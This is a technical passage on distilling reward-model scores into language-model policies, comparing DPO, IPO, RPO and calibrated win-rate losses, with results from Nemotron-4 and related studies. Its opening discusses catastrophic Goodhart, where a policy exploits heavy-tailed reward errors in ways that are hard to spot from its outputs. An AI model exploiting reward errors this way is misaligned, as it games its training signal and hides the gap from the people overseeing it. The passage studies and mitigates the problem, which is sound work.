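The average utility in this case approaches 1 as the threshold rises, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because selection among the mediocre responses still favors those at the top of their range. With either limit, the true utility eventually stops improving as selection gets stronger, whereas with independent errors it would grow without bound. The exact solution under a KL penalty has the same limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, because the weight of the lucky mediocre responses grows roughly as $e^{2/\beta^2}$ and the weight of the excellent ones only as $e^{1/(2\beta^2)}$.

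An earlier version of the argument appeared on the forum LessWrong as *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*. The post originally described it as impossible to tell from a policy's actions whether it was exploiting the reward in this way. One commenter objected that reinforcement learning can hardly learn to give responses with extreme rewards without sampling them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers. In response, "impossible" was changed to "difficult", but the worry remained for future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect. The objection is stronger for offline distillation, because every score exists before training starts and a developer can read the highest-scoring responses first. Reading them doesn't help with errors of ordinary size, like A's score of 3. Another commenter concluded that without independence almost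 any outcome is possible, which seems right as a summary of what the theory can predict.

The post also suggested replacing the KL penalty with a cap on how far the odds of any action can rise. Bounded scores have a similar effect through the limit $e^{B/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues list bounded or light-tailed rewards among the ways to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that bounding a reward can misrepresent the goal when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

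Another option is to replace the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the probability ratio, whereas KL averages its logarithm, so the Rényi divergence penalizes rare but huge increases in probability more heavily. In the $t^{-3}$ example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 at a threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 at a million, whereas the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite for a family of heavy tails that are lighter than $t^{-3}$. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through chosen tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement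 than KL did.

The step that removes $Z$ from the regression does not require a KL penalty. With a chi-square penalty, the score margin between two responses with nonzero probability under the optimal policy equals $2\beta$ times the difference between their probability ratios $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with no logarithm. A distillation loss could target that quantity, but probability ratios for whole responses vary over so many orders of magnitude that fitting them by squared error would probably be difficult.

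A better reward model may do more than any of these penalties. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies with PPO on an ordinary proxy reward and on a pessimistic one, built to avoid overrating responses unlike its training data. With the ordinary reward, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward, the policy without the penalty did better. These experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't test the regression directly. But errors in the scores carry over to the exact solution whichever algorithm reaches it, and lowering the inflated scores removes those errors without weakening what the policy learns from the correct scores.

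## Preparing the reward scores, the response pairs and their scale

Before training, a developer has to choose a reward model, collect responses for it to score, and decide how much a given score difference should change the policy. These choices matter a lot because the policy also copies the reward model's errors.

### Choosing the reward model

In the simplest recipe, the developer trains a reward model on the preference labels, scores the same response pairs with it, and trains the policy on the resulting margins. Fisch and colleagues treat this as the natural choice. Reusing the data adds no new information about what people want, but it can soften labels that look more certain than they are, because the reward model has also learned from similar pairs with the opposite label.

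The softening fails if the reward model has memorized its training pairs, because its margins on them are then large and the policy becomes nearly as overconfident as it would with DPO. A developer could guard against this by splitting the preference data in two, training a reward model on each half, and scoring each half with the model trained on the other. Fisch and colleagues scored the pairs that their reward models had trained on, so their results don't show how much a split would help.

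The developer can also use a reward model from elsewhere, even one far larger than the policy. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used a reward model with 340 billion parameters to score responses for policies of 8 and 70 billion, and then to judge the finished policies. Their main results therefore show how well a policy can learn from scores that are correct by definition, not how much a large but fallible reward model would help. Fisch and colleagues built their reward models and policies from the same small model, PaLM 2 XS, so their gains did not come from using a larger reward model.

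### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported early signs that DPO policies generalize about as well as PPO policies, and called for a more thorough study. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit reward models with the implicit rewards learned by DPO, using three open models trained on preference data. For the explicit reward model, they added an output layer that gives a score and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. For the implicit one, they trained the same model with DPO and used $\beta$ times the log ratio as the score.

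They then counted how often each reward gave the preferred response the higher score, first on held-out pairs from the training dataset and then on five other datasets. They repeated this for three training sets: UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's labels, and Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, which have human labels. Averaging their results over the three training sets gives these accuracies, in percent:

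| Model | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, other datasets | Implicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5 | 73.4 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8 | 78.8 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 77.8 | 67.3 | 64.1 |

The explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, where the explicit reward was more accurate in 52 percent of runs. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90 percent of runs, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. Guessing would score 50 percent, so a 3-point gap is roughly a sixth of the explicit model's lead over guessing. The pattern is clearest for Gemma 7B trained on HH-RLHF, whose implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit one on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and 2 points less accurate on other datasets.

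The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. To change only the responses, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new answers that versions of Llama 3 8B wrote to its held-out prompts. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both tests.

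An exception was Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena. Its implicit reward was about a point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset, and scored 60.1 percent against 56.3 on RewardBench, a collection of difficult test pairs. With the other two training sets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points. The implicit reward trailed most when the test data differed greatly from the training data, such as when it was trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar, where it was 5 points behind.

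Distillation copies the size of the margin between two scores, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A reward model could order every pair correctly and still have margins ten times too large. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, accuracy on held-out pairs also hardly predicted the quality of DPO policies. Lin and colleagues tested whether the advantage carries over to a policy. They trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a reward model picked the best and worst of eight new responses to each prompt. The final policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, was 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model and 11.1 percent with the implicit one, up from 10.1 percent after the first round of DPO.

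That result comes from one small model, and the reward model only ranked the responses. Sun and colleagues had a less encouraging result, in which policies trained online against a reward model learned from preference pairs did worse than policies trained with DPO on the same pairs. The evidence supports choosing an explicit reward model over an implicit one as the source of scores, but a 3-point advantage in accuracy is too small to make the scores safe to optimize without limit.

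### Choosing the responses and prompts

The regression can use response pairs from any source, but responses sampled from the reference policy are the most likely to cover what the trained policy generates at the start, because the trained policy begins as a copy of the reference. Sun and colleagues sampled several responses from their starting model for each of 120,000 prompts and kept the highest-scoring response and a random one. Training on four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference.

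*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison of human labels with reward model scores in image generation. It uses Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise step by step. An earlier project had trained SDXL with DPO on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images. Lee and colleagues took the same prompts, generated 16 new images for each with SDXL, and used Pickscore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, to select the best and the worst.

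DPO did about equally well on the new pairs and the human-labelled ones. Switching from the human-labelled pairs to the new ones raised the average Pickscore from 22.71 to 22.74 but lowered a separate measure of how well images match their prompts from 0.834 to 0.825. Replacing DPO's loss with regression onto graded targets, on the same new images, raised these figures to 22.83 and 0.838. The differences are small, but they suggest that the improvement came from using the size of the margins and not from the new images.

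The choice of prompts had a modest effect in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They trained one 8-billion-parameter policy on prompts from real conversations and another on synthetic prompts. On held-out real conversations, the first policy beat the starting model 70.5 percent of the time and the second 67.3 percent. On AlpacaEval's prompts, which came from neither source, the second did slightly better, at 73.3 percent to the first's 71.6 percent, although the confidence intervals overlap.

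Adding unfamiliar prompts improves coverage but makes the scores less reliable. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the explicit reward models averaged 76.6 percent accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 66.3 percent on the others. Some of that drop may reflect different annotators and harder pairs, but a developer who adds prompts from a new domain should still expect less accurate scores there. Labelling a few hundred pairs from that domain would show how much accuracy drops.

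### What scoring costs

A reward model processes all the tokens of a prompt and a finished response in one pass. A language model needs 500 sequential steps to write a 500-token response, because each token depends on the ones before it. The total arithmetic can be similar, but hardware does it much faster in a single pass.

A developer can also divide the responses among many machines, store one score for each, and shut down the reward model before training begins. In online training, generation and scoring continue until training ends. Sun and colleagues could run at most 250 steps of online training for their 70-billion-parameter policy, which covered 13 percent of the prompts, while their offline runs covered all of them.

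If the responses don't exist yet, the developer has to generate them, but only once, and can do so in parallel. Training a reward model takes additional compute. On about 100,000 pairs, Lin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 36 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. DPO took roughly twice as long because it made two passes through the data, so training a reward model of the policy's size would add about half the time of a DPO run. Changing $\beta$ afterwards requires retraining the policy but no new scores.

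### Why only the ratio of multiplier to beta matters

Sun and colleagues multiply the reward model's margin by a score multiplier, $\eta$, before matching it. Write $\Delta r$ for the score margin between two responses and $\delta$ for the implicit margin before multiplication by $\beta$, that is, the change in the log of the two responses' probability ratio since training began. The squared error is then

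$$(\beta\delta-\eta\,\Delta r)^2=\beta^2\left(\delta-\frac{\eta}{\beta}\,\Delta r\right)^2 .$$

The target for $\delta$ is $\eta\,\Delta r/\beta$, so doubling $\eta$ has the same effect on it as halving $\beta$. Sun and colleagues therefore fixed $\eta$ at 1 for the squared error and tuned only $\beta$. The factor $\beta^2$ in front of the squared error changes the size of the gradient but not the solution, and Adam, the optimizer in their experiments, largely cancels it by rescaling its steps. With a KL divergence instead of the squared error, $\eta$ and $\beta$ have separate effects and need separate tuning.

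Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and two responses differ in score by 0.7. At $\beta=1$, the regression target is a change of 0.7 nats (units of natural logarithm) in the log-odds, which about doubles the odds of the better response relative to the worse one. At $\beta=0.1$, the target is a change of 7 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 1,100. If the reward model is a calibrated Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.7 means that people prefer the better response about two times out of three, or at odds of 2 to 1. The target therefore multiplies the policy's odds by the human preference odds at $\beta=1$, and by the tenth power of those odds at $\beta=0.1$.

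Scores from other reward models can't be interpreted this way. A reward can be an aesthetic score from 1 to 10, a probability between 0 and 1, or the dot product of two embeddings, and a gap of 0.7 means something different in each. Even Bradley-Terry scores grow as training continues, so two reward models that order responses identically can need very different values of $\beta$.

A $\beta$ that works in one project is therefore a poor guide to the next. Fisch and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100, which for a gap of 0.7 gives targets from 70 nats down to 0.007. They found that the best $\beta$ was lower when their preference data favored longer summaries and higher when it favored shorter ones. Lee and colleagues worked with image models, where their implicit reward has a different unit because it is built from errors in predicting noise. They searched between 300 and 1,000 for SDXL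 and between 30 and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3 medium.

### Normalizing the scores

Subtracting the mean from the reward scores has no effect, because any constant subtracted from all of a prompt's scores cancels in the margin between two responses. Dividing the scores rescales the margin, and the effect depends on the divisor.

Dividing every score in the dataset by the same number is equivalent to changing $\beta$. It preserves the relative sizes of the margins and makes values of $\beta$ easier to compare across reward models. The divisor should measure how much scores vary among responses to the same prompt. If the average score varies by 3 points from prompt to prompt but responses to the same prompt differ by only 0.5, the standard deviation of all the scores mostly reflects differences between prompts, which don't affect the margins. Dividing by it would make the targets much smaller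 than intended.

Mao and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation for each prompt. This limits the influence of prompts with widely spread scores, but it also enlarges the margins on prompts where all the responses are nearly tied and the differences may be mostly noise. With only two responses per prompt, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so the normalized gap is always 2, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 10. The regression then gives every pair the same target, as IPO does, and keeps only the order from the reward model. A developer who normalizes by prompt therefore needs more than two responses for each, and even then loses the information about which prompts have larger differences in quality.

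If some held-out pairs have human labels, the developer can instead choose the divisor that makes the margins best predict those labels. In the earlier example, where margins of 3 should have been 1.4, the divisor would be about 2.2. Dividing by it puts the scores in Bradley-Terry units without changing their order, and this works even for reward models that were not trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

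### Converting scores into win rates

Lee and colleagues replace each score with the probability that the response beats a typical response from the reference policy. They generate $N$ images for a prompt, score them all, and define the calibrated reward of image $i$ as

$$R_{\text{ca}}(y_i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma\big(r(y_i)-r(y_j)\big).$$

Each term is the Bradley-Terry probability that image $i$ beats image $j$, so the average lies between 0 and 1. If four images score 0, 1, 2 and 6, their calibrated rewards are 0.13, 0.34, 0.54 and 0.99. If the reward model instead gives the last image an outlier score of 60, its calibrated reward rises only to 1.00 and the others barely change. The calibrated gap between the top two images grows from 0.45 to 0.46, while the raw gap grows from 4 to 58.

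The training loss has the form of reward distillation, with the calibrated gap as the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_{\text{ca}}(y^+)-R_{\text{ca}}(y^-)-\beta\,(R_\theta(y^+)-R_\theta(y^-))\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse image, and $R_\theta$ replaces the log ratio, which is intractable for a diffusion model. To compute $R_\theta$, Lee and colleagues add random noise to an image and measure how much better the trained model predicts the noise than the reference model does. The expectation averages over the noise and its strength.

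The method is closely related to IPO, whose optimal margins are also differences in win rates when responses appear in many comparisons. Real datasets seldom contain such comparisons, so Lee and colleagues use the reward model to fill them in.

The experiments compared the method with DPO and IPO, using one reward model at a time for training and three as judges. MPS measures general human preference, VQAscore measures whether the image matches the prompt, and VILA measures aesthetic quality. On SDXL, the model trained on MPS beat the original model in 61.1 percent of comparisons judged by MPS, compared with 58.5 percent for DPO and 56.8 percent for IPO.

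Training on VILA is a better test for overoptimization because VILA doesn't take the prompt as input. All three methods raised the VILA win rate above 50 percent, to 83.1 percent for the calibrated method, 81.8 for DPO and 76.1 for IPO. The VQAscore win rate fell to 46.4 percent for DPO, 48.5 for IPO and 49.6 for the calibrated method. The calibrated method gained the most on VILA, the proxy, and lost the least on VQAscore, which measures something VILA doesn't capture. However, DPO and IPO both discard the size of the margins, so this comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from win rates specifically or from graded targets in general.

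Win rates all use the same scale, which also makes it easier to combine reward models. VQAscore is a probability, not a Bradley-Terry score, so Lee and colleagues defined the chance that one image beats another as its score divided by the sum of the two. They averaged the three win rates for each image. With this reward and a rule that pairs images strong on the combined measures with weak ones, SDXL's overall score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects.

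The conversion to win rates removes large real differences along with false ones, because an image that leads all its rivals by 5 points and one that leads them by 50 both end up near 1. The win rates also still depend on the scale of the raw scores. If a developer multiplies the scores by a large constant, every comparison becomes nearly certain and the win rates reflect only the images' ranks.

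Converting scores to win rates against the reference policy also doesn't correct a wrong order. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where the reward model wrongly gave A the highest score, A still has the highest win rate. At $\beta=1$, using win rates instead of the original scores lowers A's probability under the trained policy from 0.81 to 0.58, and the true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.61 instead of to 0.31. But at $\beta=0.1$, A's probability rises to 0.94 even with win rates. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which protects the policy only if $\beta$ is not too small.

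### Recognizing a wrong scale

A developer can catch many mistakes before training by listing the targets $\eta\,\Delta r/\beta$ for all the pairs. If a typical target is 0.01 nats, the policy will hardly change. If it is 50 nats for two responses of 100 tokens each, the log-probabilities of the 200 tokens have to move by 0.25 nats on average, which is a large change for a fluent model. A few targets far above the rest will dominate a squared loss, since a target ten times as large contributes a hundred times as much at the start of training. These pairs are worth checking, because an extreme gap is often a scoring error. Capping the gap removes most of its influence.

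During training, it helps to plot the implicit margins against the scaled score margins for held-out pairs. If they agree but new samples look like the reference policy's, the scale is too small, and the developer should lower $\beta$ or raise $\eta$. If the implicit margins are far below their targets but the KL divergence on new samples is already high, the targets are too large, and the developer should raise $\beta$. If both the margins and the KL divergence are low, the policy more likely needs more training or a higher learning rate, and changing $\beta$ would hide the problem.

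None of these checks shows which $\beta$ gives the best policy, and neither do the distilled reward model's own scores. Under the exact solution, lowering $\beta$ raises the average proxy reward or leaves it unchanged, because the average's rate of increase with respect to $1/\beta$ is the variance of the scores. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by that average will always choose the smallest value on the list. Choosing $\beta$ requires a separate evaluation, such as human comparisons or scores from a reward model trained on different data.

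## Matching score margins with squared error or KL divergence

Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA introduced in 2024, is a family of losses that measure the distance between the policy's margin and the reward model's, using squared error or another measure. For two responses to the same prompt, let $a$ be the policy's implicit margin, which is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between them since training began. Let $b$ be the target, which is the reward model's margin times the score multiplier $\eta$. An RPO loss is the average over pairs of a distance $\mathbb{D}[a\,\|\,b]$ that is zero only when $a=b$. The method in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.

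### Two distances and their gradients

Sun and colleagues study two distances. The squared distance is the regression loss again, with a factor of one half:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{sq}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{sq}}}{\partial a}=a-b.$$

The other distance first converts each margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that $\sigma(b)$ is the chance that the first response wins according to the scores and $\sigma(a)$ is the chance according to the policy. It then takes the KL divergence between the two:

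$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\quad\text{with } p=\sigma(a),\ q=\sigma(b),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}}{\partial a}=\sigma(a)-\sigma(b).$$

Sun and colleagues call this the backward Bernoulli KL divergence. A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, and "backward" means that the average is taken over the target's distribution, not the policy's. This divergence is unrelated to the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The gradient is simple because the terms containing only $b$ are constants, which leaves $-\sigma(b)\log\sigma(a)-(1-\sigma(b))\log\sigma(-a)$, the ordinary logistic loss with $\sigma(b)$ as a label between 0 and 1.

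Both distances have a single minimum, at $a=b$. A policy that can match every target therefore ends up the same under either, and the earlier result about full coverage applies to both. They differ in the size of their gradients on pairs the policy has not yet fitted, which in practice are nearly all pairs.

| Policy's margin $a$ | Target $b$ | Squared gradient | KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.23 |
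| 0 | 6 | −6 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 60 | −60 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 12 | −6 | −0.0025 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.0025 |

A negative gradient means that training raises the margin. The policy is 6 short of its target in both the second and fourth rows, so the squared-error gradient is the same. The KL gradient is 200 times smaller in the fourth row, because raising the margin from 6 to 12 only increases the probability of winning from 99.75 to 99.9994 percent.

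KL divergence is more robust than squared error to mistakenly large reward margins. Suppose a network currently gives two pairs a margin of 0, and the reward model gives one a margin of 6 and the other, by mistake, a margin of 60. The squared-error gradient is ten times as large on the second pair, while the KL gradient is almost the same on both. If the network has to give the same margin to two pairs with targets of 0 and 6, squared error is minimized at 3 and KL divergence at 1.09. Raising the larger target to 60 moves the squared-error minimum to 30 and the KL minimum to 1.10.

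This robustness also means that the KL loss corrects overshoot more weakly than squared error does. In the last row of the table, the policy has overshot its target by 6, and the KL gradient pulling it back is only 0.0025. For pairs with large score margins, the KL form is close to DPO. With a target of 6 and a current margin of 3, its gradient is −0.045, compared with −0.047 for DPO and −3 for squared error. The graded target matters mainly for close pairs. With a target of 0.5 and a current margin of 2, DPO's gradient is −0.12, which still increases the margin, while the KL gradient is 0.26, which reduces it.

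Whether a margin is large depends on $\beta$ and $\eta$. Multiplying both by the same factor leaves the target log ratio, $\eta\,\Delta r/\beta$, unchanged. This makes no important difference under squared error, but it changes the shape of the KL loss. When $a$ and $b$ are both small, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is approximately $(a-b)^2/8$, so the KL form behaves like squared error. When they are large, the gradient becomes small long before the policy reaches its target. For example, with $\beta=\eta=100$ and a score margin of 1, the target is a change of 1 nat in the log-odds, but the gradient falls to about 1 percent of its initial size after only 0.05 nats. The KL form therefore requires tuning both $\beta$ and $\eta$, while squared error requires tuning only their ratio.

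### DPO, conservative DPO and IPO as special cases

DPO is the KL form with an infinite target. If $b=\infty$, then $\sigma(b)=1$, the second term of the divergence vanishes, and the first becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$. With finite reward model scores, the loss approaches the DPO loss as the multiplier $\eta$ grows, so $\eta$ controls how close the graded targets are to plain labels.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023 for noisy labels, assumes that each label is correct with probability $c$. Its loss is

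$$-c\log\sigma(a)-(1-c)\log\sigma(-a),$$

which is the KL form with the constant target $b=\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy. If 90 percent of labels are correct, the target is 2.20 for every pair.

IPO uses the squared distance with a constant target of 1/2, so it differs from cDPO with $c=0.62$ only in the distance.

Sun and colleagues fit several other methods into the family. BRAIn uses the KL form with $\beta$ and $\eta$ both equal to 1. Direct Nash optimization scores a response by its expected win rate against the policy's own responses, which resembles the calibrated rewards that Lee and colleagues used for images. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length, fits less well. Sun and colleagues obtain it by setting the reference log-probability proportional to length, but they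 acknowledge that no valid probability distribution has this property. The algebra also doesn't quite work, because such a reference would subtract a multiple of the length from the log-probability instead of dividing by the length.

### More than two responses per prompt

With $K$ responses to a prompt, each response has its own implicit reward and scaled score:

$$a_k=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)},\qquad b_k=\eta\,r(x,y_k).$$

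Comparing $a_k$ with $b_k$ directly would bring back the unknown constant $\beta\log Z(x)$. The squared form removes it by subtracting from each value the average of the others:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{sq}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat a_k-\hat b_k)^2,\qquad \hat a_k=a_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}a_j,\qquad \hat b_k=b_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}b_j.$$

The KL form removes it with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1 and gives the same result if every number rises by the same amount:

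$$q^a_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},\qquad q^b_k=\frac{e^{b_k}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}},\qquad \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q^b_k\log\frac{q^b_k}{q^a_k}.$$

The derivative with respect to $a_k$ is $\frac{K}{K-1}(\hat a_k-\hat b_k)$ for the squared form and $q^a_k-q^b_k$ for the KL form. With two responses, the KL form reduces to its pairwise version, and the squared form is twice its pairwise version.

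Suppose a reward model scores four responses 0, 1, 2 and 6, $\eta$ is 1, and training has not begun, so every $a_k$ is zero. The last two columns show the case where the best response scores 60 instead of 6.

| Score | Squared gradient | KL gradient | Squared, top score 60 | KL, top score 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 28.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 26.2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 24.4 | 0.25 |
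| 6 or 60 | −6.7 | −0.72 | −78.7 | −0.75 |

With squared error, one extreme score changes the gradient for every response to the prompt. The response that scored 2 was nearly neutral before, but now training pushes its probability down hard. The KL gradients change little because they always lie between −1 and 1. A drawback of the KL form is that it treats the responses that scored 0 and 2 almost alike, even when the top score is correct.

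### The online squared form is REINFORCE

If the policy generates the responses during training, the squared form becomes a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Maximizing the average reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimizing the average, over the policy's own responses, of

$$f(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\eta\,r(x,y).$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, estimates the gradient of this average by sampling responses and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its $f$. The policy also appears inside $f$, but this contributes nothing on average because the expected gradient of a log-probability is zero. The estimate is noisy, so the leave-one-out version (RLOO) subtracts from each weight the average $f$ of the other samples:

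$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}f_j\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_k\mid x).$$

In the notation of the squared form, $f_k=a_k-b_k$, so the expression in parentheses is exactly $\hat a_k-\hat b_k$. The loss's derivative with respect to $a_k$ is $\frac{K}{K-1}$ times that expression, and the gradient of $a_k$ is $\beta\,\nabla\log\pi(y_k\mid x)$. Multiplying the two and adding over the responses gives

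$$\nabla\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{sq}}=\frac{\beta K^2}{K-1}\;g.$$

The two gradients are proportional on every batch. The constant of proportionality is $5.3\beta$ for four responses, and an optimizer such as Adam mostly cancels it.

The same identity appears in earlier work on approximating probability distributions. In *VarGrad*, Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) used the variance of the log ratio between an approximate distribution and its target as a loss. They proved that the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of the KL divergence when the samples come from the approximate distribution. With the policy as the approximation and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ as the target, this is the RPO result. They stress that the samples must stay fixed during differentiation, so in code the developer draws the responses, stops gradients from flowing through the sampling step, and then differentiates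 the loss. They also show that, under some assumptions, the leave-one-out average is close to the best possible value to subtract when the approximation is very far from or very near its target, which helps explain why RLOO works well.

Online distillation with squared error is therefore equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning, and its regression form does not protect against the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. The equivalence fails for offline responses. The loss still has the right minimum under full coverage, but its gradient is no longer the reinforcement learning gradient.

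The online KL form replaces RLOO's weights with $q^a_k-q^b_k$. These weights are zero for every set of samples once the policy equals $\pi^*$, so the optimum is the same, but the updates don't follow the gradient of the reinforcement learning objective.

### First use in Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA developed RPO for a language model with 340 billion parameters, described in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). More than 98 percent of the alignment data was synthetic. A reward model of the same size, trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples, ranked the responses in most of the pairs. Because each response already had a score, NVIDIA chose not to reduce each pair's scores to a preference label.

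NVIDIA first tried DPO and ran into the problems that theory predicts. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell as the gap between them grew, even when the preferred responses were good. Long training runs overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA partly countered these problems by adding a small supervised loss that raises the probability of the preferred responses. It attributed much of the remaining trouble to the fact that DPO ignores how much better the preferred response is, which made the model unlearn rejected responses that were only slightly worse.

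The final recipe had one DPO stage on 160,000 examples, followed by three rounds of RPO with the KL distance on 300,000 examples. Each round used the previous checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference policy. NVIDIA fixed $\eta$ at 1, searched for $\beta$ between 0.001 and 1, and kept the supervised loss with a weight of 0.00001. The scores came from a model that predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, so they are not in Bradley-Terry units, and $\sigma(b)$ is only a convenient way to map values into the range 0 to 1.

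| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (math) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (instructions, whole prompt) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

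Three rounds of RPO improved every metric overall, but scores fell on HumanEval in the second round and on MT-Bench in the third. NVIDIA's claim that RPO improved every metric uniformly and that the model kept improving with more rounds is therefore true only of the three rounds taken together. Most of the gain came in the first round, including 16.5 points on IFEval.

These results can't show that the scores caused the gains, because the RPO stage also had nearly twice as many examples as the DPO stage and a looser filter on the preferred responses. NVIDIA reports no DPO run on the same 300,000 examples. The benchmarks are independent of the reward model, though, so the gains are not just higher proxy rewards.

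### Comparing the losses under an exact judge

Sun and colleagues ran the missing control the following year. They used the Nemotron-4 reward model as the judge and treated its scores as exact. Their starting policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, first trained on 100,000 responses from the Nemotron-4 chat model. They then trained copies with different losses and measured the average score of each policy's responses and how often those responses outscored the starting policy's.

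The offline runs made one pass through the 120,000 prompts in batches of 256. Sun and colleagues chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by average score on 1,024 validation prompts, then reported results on another 1,024 prompts from real conversations and on 805 from AlpacaEval. The 8-billion-parameter results average three runs, and the 70-billion-parameter results come from one run each. The table gives results for the held-out real conversations.

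| Loss | Responses per prompt | 8B score | 8B win rate (%) | 70B score | 70B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 5.284 | 50 | 5.469 | 50 |
| DPO, offline | 2 | 5.503 | 70.5 | 5.805 | 81.7 |
| SimPO, offline | 2 | 5.533 | 71.6 | 5.794 | 79.6 |
| KTO, offline | 2 | 5.453 | 65.8 | 5.657 | 68.9 |
| RPO with KL, offline | 2 | 5.496 | 69.1 | 5.774 | 78.7 |
| RPO with KL, offline | 4 | 5.525 | 70.2 | 5.788 | 77.1 |
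| RPO squared, offline | 2 | 5.448 | 63.3 | 5.710 | 72.1 |
| RPO squared, offline | 4 | 5.445 | 60.1 | 5.740 | 76.1 |
| RPO with KL, online | 4 | 5.660 | 78.6 | 5.916 | 85.7 |
| RPO squared, online (RLOO) | 4 | 5.617 | 77.9 | 5.796 | 78.5 |

KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad, without comparing them in pairs.

DPO, which used only the labels, did as well as the KL form of RPO, which used the full scores. At 8 billion parameters, DPO averaged 5.503 and the KL form 5.496, a difference well inside the 95 percent intervals of about ±0.015. On AlpacaEval at that size, the KL form was slightly ahead, with a win rate of 72.8 percent to DPO's 71.6. At 70 billion, DPO was slightly ahead on both sets of prompts. The squared form, the loss that Fisch and colleagues and Mao and colleagues proposed, was clearly worse. It achieved about three quarters of DPO's gain in average score at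 8 billion parameters, and its win rate at 70 billion was almost 10 points lower than DPO's.

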